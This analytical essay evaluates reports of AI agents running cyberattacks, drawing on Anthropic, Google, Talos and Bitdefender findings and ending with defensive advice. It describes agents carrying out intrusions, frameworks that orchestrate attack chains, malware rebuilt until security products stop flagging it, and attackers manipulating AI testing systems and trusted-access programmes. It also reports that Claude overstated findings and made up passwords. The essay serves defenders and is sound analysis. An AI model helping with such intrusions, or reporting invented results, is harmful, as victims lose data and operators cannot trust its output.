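The line between people's work and AI's isn't always clear. In three cases, software narrowed the choices before a person made the final decision. GTG-10007's operators chose the kinds of organisation to scan, and the workflow then used each round of findings to expand the target list for the next. GTG-50020's workflow retested its agents' findings before adding them to a report for the operator. Some of the ShinyHunters affiliates' stolen credentials went through a process that graded them for resale.

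A later case seems to challenge the caveat more directly. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google's analysts believe AI ran every stage of an intrusion without human involvement. The system found flaws, wrote exploits and used them. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

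Google's claim covers the intrusion, so a person may have chosen the websites beforehand or used the data afterwards. Somebody also had to set up the system and supply its API keys. The case therefore shows that attackers can automate the middle of an operation, but not that they have given up the decisions Anthropic says they kept.

It's also debatable whether this was the first such attack. Two months earlier, Anthropic had described GTG-50020's agents finding and exploiting weaknesses in live systems without supervision. Google may be using a stricter definition, since its case also included research into new flaws.

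Anthropic also cautions that autonomy and harm are "separate axes". Autonomy lets attackers work faster and reach more victims at lower cost, but the severity of a breach depends on many other things, such as what the stolen account can open and how sensitive the data is. A person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises, while GTG-10007's thirteen collection agents needed no person and gathered material that was already public.

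Anthropic doesn't say which compromises these were or how it ranked their seriousness, so outsiders can't check the comparison. Even so, a person who uses AI to steal one prosecutor's email can do more damage than an agent that breaks into a hundred unimportant websites.

### What "a majority" means

Anthropic says that AI executed or orchestrated "a majority" of the operations in its report, but it gives no count. The sentence is in the cyber chapter, so it probably refers only to the cyber cases. The claim would be true, and even slightly understated, if it covers any group that used AI to carry out work at one or more stages, since all five groups in the table did. There is much less evidence that AI did most of the work in a majority of the operations. Anthropic says that agents did "nearly all of the work" in only one incident, the ShinyHunters affiliates' breach of a software provider.

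The same word could also mislead readers about attacks in general. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database of reported attacks in which AI use is stated or suspected, separates attacks that AI ran wholly or partly by itself from those in which it only assisted a person. As of 17 November, AI had done attack work in 79 of the 177 incidents from 2026, or about 45%. Of the 289 incidents since 2023, AI ran 25 on its own.

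The database counts published reports, so it probably overrepresents striking cases too. Someone who uses a chatbot to improve a phishing email is unlikely to appear in it. AI therefore probably does the attacking in less than 45% of all attacks that involve it.

### New flaws and familiar techniques

Anthropic also says none of the operations depended on an "entirely novel technique". This seems inconsistent with two of its cases, since GTG-10007 found previously unknown flaws in a security product and the hacktivist exploited an undocumented flaw in website software.

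The claims are compatible if a technique means a general method and a flaw means a particular mistake in a product. The hacktivist's case fits the claim less well, because Anthropic calls the undocumented flaw the campaign's "signature technique" for getting in. That campaign did depend partly on something new, though not on a new kind of attack.

The distinction matters less to a victim, because an organisation can't install a fix for a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, even when the method is familiar. It has to limit what the intruder can do next or detect the intruder's behaviour.

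Outside evidence supports the narrower claim about techniques. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked campaigns in which autonomous agents used standard tools. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had not seen AI-driven attackers exploit any new weaknesses.

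That may not stay true of the flaws themselves. Otto reports that Google counted 22 zero-days exploited in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year. The count doesn't show how many of these flaws attackers found with AI.

### Sophistication as a clue to the attacker

CyberScoop notes that investigators have long associated sophisticated operations with governments and crude ones with amateurs or petty criminals. Anthropic argues that sophistication is no longer a reliable clue, because AI gives small groups abilities that once required a large team. Google gave a similar warning the day before, as Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*.

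Anthropic linked GTG-20006 to Russian espionage partly through the group's "tradecraft", meaning its particular way of working. Tradecraft is separate from sophistication, which is how skilled the work looks, so even a group whose work looks unskilled can have recognisable habits.

AI could still make tradecraft less useful for telling groups apart. Anthropic says the hacktivist, the ShinyHunters affiliates and GTG-20006 all worked in similar ways, and groups that use the same AI tools may become even more alike. The company concludes that intent now distinguishes state groups from others better than sophistication does. But investigators have to infer intent from the victims and from what the attackers do with the data. That worked fairly well for GTG-20006, which focused on Ukrainian officials and drone makers, but less well for GTG-10007, which attacked Chinese companies and also scanned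 foreign ministries.

Investigators who see only the attack may therefore have little evidence to work with. Google attributed the automated attack to Russian speakers based on Russian-language comments in the code, but didn't name a group or government.

Anthropic's cases show that small groups can now do a great deal of work, but not that they can do everything a state can, so its claim that AI has "leveled the playing field" between them goes further than this evidence. An intelligence service can still fund an operation for years without making a profit, and it can protect its staff from arrest at home. The hacktivist's victims, such as political parties and media outlets, were also probably easier targets than a defence ministry.

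After analysing 832 accounts it had banned, Anthropic concluded that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. Dividing an operation among agents and recognising when they have gone wrong is still a skill, though perhaps one that more people can learn.

### Why cheaper labour brings in new targets

Anthropic argues that AI reduces the labour and skill each campaign needs while leaving the potential payoff largely unchanged. Victims once barely worth attacking then become profitable, and attackers have a reason to go after more of them with less effort on each.

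An attacker breaks even when the payment from a victim, multiplied by the chance of receiving it, equals the cost of the attack. The table extends the earlier hypothetical, in which one victim in 20 pays and the attacker's time is worth $50 an hour.

| How the attacker works | Cost per attack | Payment needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours by hand | $2,000 | $40,000 |
| 2 hours of supervision and $100 of AI use | $200 | $4,000 |
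| 2 hours of supervision and stolen API keys | $100 | $2,000 |

Many more organisations can pay $4,000 than $40,000. The attacker can also handle 20 victims instead of one in a 40-hour week. Spies might likewise now find it worthwhile to read the mail of a junior official or a minor supplier.

The tasks that people still did limit the savings. If reviewing stolen data and negotiating took another ten hours per victim, the cost in the second row would rise to $700 and the break-even payment to $14,000. Payoffs could also fall as attacks increase, because more stolen data would be for sale and victims might become less willing to pay.

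Anthropic's cases only partly support the argument. GTG-50020's attacks on about thirty AI companies in four days fit the pattern of many attempts with little effort on each. But Anthropic doesn't say how many victims would have been unprofitable to attack before, and several of the reported breaches were at organisations holding millions of records, which criminals would have wanted anyway. Anthropic also cites breaches completed in "two to three hours", although the shortest time in its case accounts is about three hours.

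### Ready-made attack frameworks

Attackers can use publicly available frameworks to divide an operation among AI agents, connect the agents to hacking tools and pass results from one step to the next, so they don't have to design such a system themselves. Many of these frameworks began as software for red teaming, in which security staff attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses.

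Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a Chinese state-sponsored group using AI to orchestrate attacks. Anthropic now says this approach has spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Some groups built their own frameworks, but GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 used public ones. Someone who downloads a framework gets much of the orchestration ready-made, which partly undercuts the idea that orchestration separates dangerous attackers from the rest.

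Google also saw the frameworks used against a US aerospace organisation and organisations in Asia, according to Otto. The NCSC said organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving them. It attributed attackers' lower costs largely to the frameworks' wide availability, combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of AI access, as Martin reports.

The frameworks search exhaustively and learn quickly from failed attempts, but the NCSC found that this makes them noisy and easy to detect. It warned that future versions might be designed for stealth.

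## Whether attackers' use of AI has spread to later stages

Attackers were using AI inside victims' networks by mid-2025, and researchers outside Anthropic have found other groups doing the same. It's less clear how common this is or how fast it is growing. In Anthropic's count of banned accounts, most attackers wanted help with preparation, such as writing malware, and only about one in 15 used Claude for lateral movement.

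### Later stages in 2025

One case in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) covered almost the whole kill chain. A criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-2002 used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for it, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in about a month. Claude looked for ways in, collected passwords, helped the criminal move through networks and sorted the stolen data. It then analysed victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to about $500,000.

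AI did more with the proceeds in the GTG-2002 case than in any of the five main cases from September 2026, where at most it helped build a shop or a search service for stolen data. GTG-2002 also had a less automated version of GTG-20006's rebuild cycle, in which agents checked and rebuilt malware by themselves. When the first attempts to hide a piece of GTG-2002's malware failed, Claude suggested others, but Anthropic doesn't describe agents running the cycle on their own.

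The same report describes a Chinese actor who used Claude for nine months in attacks on critical infrastructure in Vietnam. The actor used it for advice and programming across 12 of the 14 tactics that ATT&CK then listed, so AI assisted with most of the attack but did not run it.

GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group whose campaign Anthropic detected in September 2025, gave AI much more independence. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. People chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided what data to take. Claude did most of the work between those decisions. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw and exploring the victim's systems, while a person spent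 two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the pace and volume of the activity but doesn't say what it counts as a unit of work. If it counted requests, the figure would overstate the AI's share, because software can make hundreds of requests to achieve what a skilled person does in a few steps.

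The estimate also leaves out the work of building the framework that ran the attacks. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people had to do this and that it was the most difficult part, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He thought the campaign would have needed about ten people without AI. That roughly fits the estimate, since a person who does only 10–20% of the work can in principle do the job of five to ten people.

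### The criticism of the GTG-1002 report

Many security specialists found the report hard to use or check. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise and that defenders could already detect the ready-made tools it described. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that a specialist who goes by djnn had written in a blog post that almost nothing in the report was verifiable. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and other partners but did not want to publish them.

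The criticism about indicators applies much less to the September 2026 report, which includes them for several groups. But indicators such as file hashes and server addresses can't resolve a concern raised by Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA. She welcomed the disclosure but said outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had to step in, or how reliable the results were.

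Anthropic had reported earlier that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made things up, such as passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. But it gave no error rate, and the September case studies include even less about mistakes. It's therefore hard to tell whether AI saved the attackers most of the labour or replaced some of it with checking.

Anthropic also corrected its own summary the day after publication, changing a claim that the AI had made "thousands of requests per second" to one that it had made thousands in total, often several per second. The lower rate is still too fast for a person at a keyboard, so it supports the claim of automation. It doesn't show how much judgement the AI exercised, because a simple script can work at that speed too.

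The September report seems to have drawn much less published criticism from named experts. That may be because it contains more detail, or because AI-run attacks no longer seemed surprising ten months later. Either way, the smaller amount of criticism is poor evidence that anyone checked the report.

### A year of banned accounts

A few striking cases can't show what is typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader picture, covering 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised each account's activity, identified the techniques involved and matched them to ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations across all 14 tactics.

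| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding or weakening defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most of this is preparation, although the figure for collecting data seems inconsistent with that. The percentages combine cases where Claude collected the data itself with cases where it wrote a program to do so. An attacker who asked for a password stealer could therefore appear in several rows without using an AI agent inside a victim's network. Lateral movement is probably a better sign of live work, and only 54 accounts used Claude for it.

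AI reportedly played a role in lateral movement in three of the five main September cases. Five cases is a very small sample and the periods differ, but the contrast with 6.5% suggests that these cases are unusual in their use of AI for lateral movement, which is also what made them newsworthy.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up points for the threat the actor posed, how much the AI contributed, and the actual or possible impact. They added the points instead of multiplying them so that an account could still score highly if, for example, the actor had built working malware but had no known victim. The score therefore measures how worrying the misuse was rather than how likely an attack was to succeed.

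The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27), accounting for about 7% of the variation. GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, yet several low-risk accounts used more than 30. GTG-1002 differed in that its AI chained the steps together, which ATT&CK had no entry for.

### What changed during the year

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues attribute this largely to attackers using AI for live operations. Their other figures only modestly support that explanation.

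Guru and colleagues report that account discovery, in which an intruder finds out what user accounts a system has, rose by 8.9% between the two halves, and automated exfiltration rose by 6.2%. Phishing fell by 8.6%, and the development of tools and other capabilities fell by 12%. All four changes suggest a shift towards later stages. But they don't say whether the figures are percentage points or relative changes. If 20% of accounts had used Claude for account discovery in the first half, a relative increase of 8.9% would bring the share to about 22%, while an increase of 8.9 points would bring it to about 29%.

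Guru and colleagues call the shift "subtle". The most common techniques and the concentration on early stages stayed much the same. The median account used Claude for the same number of techniques, 16, in both halves.

The shift seems too small to explain such a large rise in risk. If each half contained 416 accounts, about 94 more accounts would have been at medium risk or above in the second half. Only 54 accounts in the whole year used Claude for lateral movement, so that activity can't explain most of the increase. Other live work, such as account discovery, may explain some of it. Better models may also have given attackers more help with the same kinds of task, which would raise the risk score without changing the stage.

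Better detection is another possible explanation, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. If Anthropic became better at finding serious attackers, those attackers' share of the banned accounts would rise even if their share of all attackers did not. The comparison is also partly circular. Live intrusions will tend to get higher risk scores because the scoring includes points for impact and for AI's contribution, so a rising score isn't separate evidence that such intrusions are more harmful.

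The choice of accounts adds further uncertainty. Guru and colleagues included only banned accounts they had enough detail on to identify techniques. This probably excluded people who asked only one suspicious question, and it may have missed careful attackers who were never caught. These two gaps could bias the results in opposite directions. Several accounts can also belong to one attacker.

The study isn't fully independent of the cases either. Its period includes GTG-1002 and overlaps the September report's by about four months. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the September groups' accounts are among the 832. If some are, the same activity would appear both as a case and as part of the trend. The study ended in March, so it can't show whether later-stage use became common in the following months, when, for example, the hacktivist GTG-50029 was active.

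### Logs from attackers' own machines

*Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes what Talos, Cisco's threat research group, learned from logs of attackers' AI use. The logs came from attackers' machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers had exposed the logs online by accident.

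This evidence complements Anthropic's because the logs cover several companies' models and preserve many of the failures. Biasini sorts the activity into writing malware, scaling up criminal campaigns and looking for software flaws. Skill made a large difference. Novices could produce tools that worked to some extent but struggled to improve them, while experts built sophisticated ones.

Several of the logs show AI working at later stages, with mixed results.

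| Operation | What AI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A French-speaking credential thief | Helped build a system that attacked web servers and collected their secrets | Output from 54 targets, from a list of 9,180 |
| A Portuguese-speaking tester in Brazil | Ran more than 500 commands, including a large password-guessing attempt | About 1.9 million guesses without a successful login |
| A Chinese-speaking operator | Took more than 4,200 actions in two sessions | Got access to private camera recordings, but failed to take over a server |
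| A toolkit called Hephaestus | Ran operations from reconnaissance to persistence without human action | A series of compromises, mostly in Southeast Asia |

Hephaestus is the most relevant of these to whether attackers' use of AI has spread to later stages. It used more than a dozen specialised agents and ran several campaigns over months, which looks much like the operating model that Anthropic says has spread since GTG-1002. The main doubt is whether attackers used it. Biasini classes Hephaestus as a red-team toolkit and says it's often hard to tell from such logs whether someone was working for a client. The Brazilian tester may likewise have had permission for some of the work.

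The French-speaking thief reached 54 victims, about 0.6% of the listed targets. That is a poor success rate, but it takes little effort if software does the work, and the total is higher than the hacktivist GTG-50029's 14. Biasini's team recovered the tools, their output and the instructions the thief had written for the AI, but no conversations in this case. The evidence that AI helped build the system is therefore stronger than the evidence that it directed the attacks.

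Biasini calls the collection of logs "significant" but doesn't give its size, so nobody can calculate how often AI reached the later stages. The sample also overrepresents careless attackers, and a state espionage group that protects its servers is unlikely to appear in it. The failures may be more typical of amateurs than of the attackers governments worry about most.

*Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes another set of logs, from a single intruder, which researchers received from the owner of a hijacked server. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* identifies the researchers as OpenAnalysis. The researchers' account says the intruder had installed both agents on the server and used them for reconnaissance, exploitation and exfiltration, with Claude doing most of the work. The files included the intruder's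 instructions and the tools the agents used. They are better evidence of AI's role than anything a victim could collect, and they don't depend on Anthropic's word, but they cover only one case.

### More malware, but hacking by hand

Attackers who use AI heavily in preparation don't necessarily use it in the later stages. In *APT36*, Schipor, Vrabie and colleagues at the security company Bitdefender examined malware that they attribute, with only medium confidence, to APT36, a Pakistan-based espionage group that mainly targets the Indian government and its embassies. They are much surer that AI helped write the malware, partly because the files contained traces of AI coding tools.

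The group produced a new variant roughly every day, several times faster than the five builds in 25 days that ReversingLabs received from GTG-20006. Many of the variants were poor. One password stealer could not send the passwords anywhere because its developers had left a placeholder in place of the server's address. Others failed once their logic became moderately complicated.

The attackers made up for this by putting several different implants on most victims' machines, so that if defenders removed one, another might keep working. They also kept older, more reliable tools as a fallback. Schipor and colleagues think the attackers aimed to exhaust defenders through volume, not to outwit them.

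Once APT36's malware was in place, people carried out the rest of the attack. The researchers even found a typing mistake in the commands the attackers sent to an infected machine. The group had greatly increased its output of malware without handing over the later stages to AI.

The case also suggests that a rebuild cycle can be hard to identify from the outside. A group that releases a new variant every day will quickly replace detected malware even if it never checks for detection. The result could look much like the work of GTG-20006's agents, though this approach wastes more effort and produces more failures. At least some of the samples date from October 2025 to January 2026, so the group may have improved since then.

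### Google, OpenAI and Microsoft

Google's regular updates on attackers' use of AI offer a rough timeline. In November 2025, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had begun using malware that calls on AI and changes its behaviour while running. The gains listed in the February *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) were in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development, all early stages. By May, Google was describing AI use on an "industrial scale".

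Google's September edition, subtitled *From Prompting to Autonomy*, focused more on agents. According to Ofonagoro (2026) in *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*, it warned of agents that automate stages of an attack and harvest credentials with less human direction. In its November 2026 edition, Google said that agents' activity had crossed "a significant threshold" and described an intrusion that its analysts think AI ran from start to finish.

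This sequence is consistent with a spread to later stages, and it's more independent of Anthropic's evidence than the 832-account study is. Google can see misuse of its own Gemini models and also draws on work by Mandiant, whose staff investigate break-ins at victims' organisations. But the changing descriptions don't show how often attackers used AI at each stage, and the analysts may have paid more attention to agents once agents became a popular topic.

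OpenAI's recent reports contain little about intrusions. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026), from February, mainly covers scams and covert influence campaigns. OpenAI's October report was also about influence operations, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). These reports don't show that attackers avoid OpenAI's models, because OpenAI, like Anthropic, chooses which cases to publish, and the intruder in the captured logs used Codex a little.

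OpenAI noted in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) that attackers may use different AI models at different points in an operation. An attacker who writes malware with one company's model and explores the victim's network with another's will look like an early-stage user to the first company and a late-stage user to the second. Anthropic's figure of 6.5% for lateral movement could therefore be too low for attackers as a whole.

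Microsoft's account of the hotel campaign doesn't help much with the trend, because it describes part of GTG-20006's own operation.

### What each company can see, and what it sells

No organisation can observe all attackers, and each is likely to miss a different part of the picture.

| Evidence | What the researchers could observe | What they were likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Guru and colleagues | Requests to Claude from banned accounts | Other companies' models, and attackers who escaped detection |
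| Biasini | Records on attackers' own machines | Attackers who protect their records |
| Schipor and colleagues | Malware, victims' machines and some of the attackers' systems | Most of what the attackers asked AI to do |
| Google | Use of Gemini, and break-ins that Mandiant investigated | Use of other models that left no trace at the victim |

Anthropic acknowledged in its GTG-1002 report that it could see only how Claude was used, but thought the case "likely reflects consistent patterns" across the most advanced models. The logs from Talos and OpenAnalysis make that more plausible, since they show attackers using other companies' agents in similar ways. The logs don't show that attackers use every model equally, or that attackers run openly available models on their own computers for the same tasks.

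Critics have also questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open models regulated out of existence, The Stack reported. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta had released open models. In *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic’s marketing*, Jones (2025) made the milder argument that such disclosures advertise Claude's capabilities and make Anthropic look like the responsible company in its industry. She also cited research suggesting that scandals usually hurt a company's image and that vague or repeated disclosures can make customers sceptical.

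The company's commercial interest is a reason to check its claims, but it doesn't make them false. The interest probably affects Anthropic's choice of cases and its broad conclusions more than its individual observations. A company has an obvious motive to publicise a state espionage group that relied on its model, and to describe the result as a fundamental change. Anthropic's admission that Claude invented passwords and its finding that few of the 832 accounts used Claude for lateral movement deserve more trust, because they make the threat look smaller.

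Google, Cisco and Bitdefender also sell security products, so their agreement that attackers use more AI is weaker evidence than agreement among disinterested observers would be. On the day Google announced that agents had crossed a threshold, it published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes a Google product for defending against autonomous attacks. Bitdefender's description of AI-written malware as mediocre is more persuasive, because a security company would usually gain more from making the malware sound dangerous.

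Anthropic could settle part of the question with data it already has, by applying one fixed set of detection rules to each month's activity and publishing the share of malicious accounts that used Claude inside a victim's network. This would distinguish a real change in attackers' behaviour from an improvement in Anthropic's ability to catch them, though it wouldn't show what attackers did with other models.

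## What the findings change for defenders

Defenders cannot rely as much as before on recognising particular malware files, and they may have only a few hours to stop a theft. But most of the measures that would have hindered the attackers in Anthropic's cases existed before attackers began using AI. The evidence that these measures still work is encouraging but limited, and much of it comes from companies that sell them.

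### Hashes cover only part of the malware

As the earlier example of signature lifetimes showed, a signature loses most of its value if the attacker soon replaces the malware. Published hashes also miss versions that already exist. Stairwell, a security company, searched for files related to the hashes in 1,085 public threat reports. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Stairwell launches Backstory to trace malware variants*, it found an average of 2.4 further malicious variants per published hash, or more than 46,000 files that the reports hadn't listed.

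On those averages, a defender who searched only for the published hashes would recognise about 29% of the versions Stairwell knew of. That share probably varies a lot between types of malware, since a few families with thousands of variants could account for much of the total.

An earlier Stairwell analysis of 769 reports from 2023 to mid-2025 found 16,104 further variants for 10,262 published hashes, or about 1.6 per hash. The rise to 2.4 in the 2026 figures could be because AI was helping attackers make more variants, but it could also be because Stairwell had collected more files or become better at matching them. The company didn't measure how many of the variants AI had produced. It released the 2026 figures with a new product for tracing related malware, so it had a commercial reason to stress what hashes miss.

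Hashes are still worth checking, but a defender who finds one malicious file should also look for similar ones. Keeping records of past files also helps, because defenders can search them again when new information arrives.

Jeff Moore, chief security officer at the clothing company H&M Group, gave another reason for defenders to focus on their own environments. Attackers can test malware against public rules and common products, he told Mitchell, but "what they can't test against is your environment". His point applies well to the checks GTG-20006's agents made against known security products, but less well once the group was inside a network, where it could learn which of its implants a product had flagged.

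Looking for signs of AI in the malware is less promising. Cisco's Talos group has released a toolkit that searches for traces such as instructions to an AI model or the addresses of AI services (Fetterman, 2026, *Introducing CAIRN*). It can find malware that contains or targets AI, but GTG-20006's agents rebuilt the malware on the attackers' side, so the finished version didn't need to contain any such trace.

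Compiling a program also removes the tidy comments that can suggest AI wrote it, as the malware analyst Lindsay Kaye points out in Zorz's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (2026). Defenders therefore shouldn't base their response on whether AI was involved.

### Whether behavioural detection still works

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on this. Unit 42 collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI, ranging from programs that used a model while running to ordinary malware with "ChatGPT" in its filename. It then checked records from December 2024 to June 2025 for these samples on customers' computers running security software from its parent company, Palo Alto Networks.

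Only 12 of the samples appeared there, and all 12 set off alerts. Most of the rest were demonstrations by researchers, files that security teams used to test their own defences, or conventional malware with AI branding. Unit 42 concludes that existing detection methods catch AI-enabled malware as they do other malware, because AI changes how people write the code but not how it runs.

Detecting all 12 samples is limited evidence of reliable detection, because they came from only five malware families. A product that missed 45% of such families would still catch all five about 5% of the time. The researchers could also search only for malware that somebody had already identified, so the 405 wouldn't have included an unrecognised build, which is what GTG-20006's agents were trying to produce. The records also end several months before the period that Anthropic's report covers.

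The most relevant samples are seven versions of FunkSec, ransomware that several researchers think AI partly wrote. Its developers compiled all seven within six days in January 2025, and the security software raised an alert for every version that ran on a customer's computer, so frequent new builds weren't enough to avoid detection. But Unit 42 doesn't report that the developers tested each build against the software and changed it until it passed, as GTG-20006's agents did.

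"Behavioural" is also a slightly loose description of what worked. The most widespread sample, a fake recipe app, reached more than 50 organisations. The products flagged it as suspicious partly because of features of the file rather than its behaviour: few programs in those organisations came from the same publisher, and the file's contents looked compressed or encrypted. They reached a final verdict after running the file in a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing suspicious programs. The study therefore supports using several kinds of detection together more than behavioural detection alone.

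Palo Alto Networks sells these products, and Stairwell sells a tool for finding what other products miss, so each company's conclusion suits its business. The two conclusions can both be true, because a security product can catch most of the malware that reaches its customers even if a list of published hashes misses most of the variants.

### Responding within hours

The fastest complete takeover in Anthropic's report, from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems, took about three hours. If a company's security staff work nine to five, Monday to Friday, an attack of that length starting at a random time would have a 67% chance of falling entirely outside those hours. For the 34-hour theft of sign-in tokens, the chance would be only 18%, because an attack that long would fit only within a weekend. Attackers don't choose their times randomly, so the real risk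 may be higher.

The first response therefore needs to be automatic. Microsoft recommends policies that estimate the risk of each sign-in, then block it or ask for further proof of identity. If a user appears to be at high risk, the system can revoke their access and require a new sign-in, so an attacker can't keep using a stolen session. The drawback is false alarms, which a diplomat might trigger by signing in from an unfamiliar country.

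This works less well for developer tokens, the kind of credential in the three-hour case, because they are often used by software, which can't respond to a request for a fingerprint. A company can automatically revoke a token that suddenly does something unusual, but it may break its own systems if the alarm is false. It can limit the damage from both a stolen token and a false alarm by giving each token access to very little.

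Short-lived credentials limit the damage even if nobody notices the theft. The table covers the theft of about 2,100 sets of tokens. It assumes, for illustration, that the attackers stole them at a steady rate over the 34 hours and that the tokens were, on average, halfway through their lives when stolen.

| Lifetime of each token | Stolen tokens still working at the end of the 34 hours |
|---|---|
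| 30 days | About 2,050 |
| 1 day | About 740 |
| 1 hour | About 30 |

In the three-hour case, a one-hour token would have given the attacker an average of 30 minutes to find another way to stay in. But agents work quickly, so 30 minutes may sometimes be enough. Short lifetimes also achieve little if the attacker can renew the tokens, as GTG-20006's scheduled jobs did. The defender also has to be able to cancel the right to renew.

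Replacing stolen credentials may not end an attack, because the attackers may have created new ones, as Anthropic says the ShinyHunters affiliates did. Defenders have to find and remove these too, which is easier if they already limit who can create credentials and get an alert whenever someone creates a powerful one.

It's better still to leave no credentials for attackers to find. Most of the confirmed breaches that Anthropic associates with frkoo, one of the affiliates, came from credentials left in public apps and code. Companies can scan their apps and code for credentials before publishing. If they find one that is already public, they have to revoke it as well as delete it, because someone may have kept a copy. An affiliate who finds nothing at one company will probably try another, so scanning protects the company more than it reduces crime overall.

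The reasoning behind all of these measures is clear, but Anthropic doesn't say which victims already used them, so its cases can't show how often the measures fail.

### Sign-in controls and guest networks

GTG-20006 could rebuild its malware as often as it liked without changing how its victims' cloud accounts checked sign-ins. This is the main advantage of identity controls over malware detection.

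Microsoft advises organisations to use passkeys and multifactor authentication, which requires more than one proof of identity. A passkey is a cryptographic key on the user's device that works only with the genuine website. Passkeys resist phishing better than passwords with one-time codes because a fake sign-in page can trick someone into typing a password and perhaps a code, but it can't use the passkey.

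Passkeys don't prevent device code phishing, which was GTG-20006's main way into cloud email. The technique abuses a sign-in feature meant for devices that can't display a normal sign-in page. The passkey works correctly on the genuine site, but the victim's sign-in gives the attacker access to the account.

Microsoft therefore recommends blocking device code sign-in wherever possible and restricting it elsewhere. This is probably the most useful single change for an organisation worried about this group, because it removes the feature the group relied on most. Some organisations will need exceptions for particular equipment, and attackers could still abuse device code sign-in where those exceptions apply.

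Organisations need malware detection as well as identity controls. The group's malware also stole tokens from people who had already signed in, and a stronger sign-in check doesn't protect a session after it has begun. If detection doesn't prevent the theft, organisations need to revoke the stolen tokens quickly.

Based on the hotel campaign, Microsoft advises travellers to treat hotel, conference and airport Wi-Fi as untrustworthy and to use a mobile connection where practical. It also advises them to refuse software updates that appear on a Wi-Fi sign-in page, to check for updates through the device's own settings, and not to reuse work passwords when registering for guest Wi-Fi.

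Microsoft also suggests telling hotels as little as possible about an employee's organisation and travel plans. GTG-20006 used hotels' guest information to decide whom to pursue. The advice makes more sense for a Ukrainian official or a drone engineer than for most travellers.

### Protecting AI keys

Anthropic advises organisations to treat AI keys as seriously as the credentials for their live services. This is sensible because attackers steal keys to sell them, save money and hide. Anthropic says one ShinyHunters affiliate used a single stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. If the key had expired after a week, the attacker would have needed at least two more to keep going for that long.

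Companies can protect AI keys as they would other important credentials, by storing them outside the program's code, replacing them regularly and limiting what each one can do. AI keys also need a spending limit and an alert for unusual use, because a thief can run up costs without touching any of the company's data. A thief who stays close to the owner's normal usage may still avoid both.

The systems that hold the keys need protection too. GTG-50020 got an AI vendor's keys by manipulating an automated testing system that held production credentials. If that system had held only a test key with a small allowance, the same trick would have gained the attacker much less. Anthropic says other attackers stole keys in a similar way from services that connect their customers to AI models.

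On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) and its partner agencies in the US and four other countries released guidance on adopting AI agents carefully. The risk from these agents is likely to grow as companies give them access to more of their systems, since an attacker who manipulates an agent may be able to use whatever the agent can.

Anthropic also tells customers to buy access only through authorised channels. It has a commercial interest in this advice, but GTG-50021 did sell cheap access and steal its buyers' credentials.

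### What AI developers can do

Anthropic bans the accounts it catches and also tries to stop harmful work as it happens. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues wrote that the company had added safeguards to its most capable models to automatically block prohibited requests, such as developing ransomware or copying out data in bulk. They said it had also updated its classifiers, which automatically look for signs of misuse, to catch the kinds of activity most common among high-risk attackers.

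Serious attackers can look ordinary except in how they combine techniques. Anthropic is therefore developing ways to detect these combinations, such as an agent carrying out many steps of an attack by itself.

Security staff who test their own networks may use AI in almost the same way as attackers. Anthropic sends some of this ambiguous work through a verification programme so that approved defenders can continue. Approved accounts then become targets, because a criminal who takes one over may get its privileges. Anthropic says some groups already try to reach restricted models through vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes.

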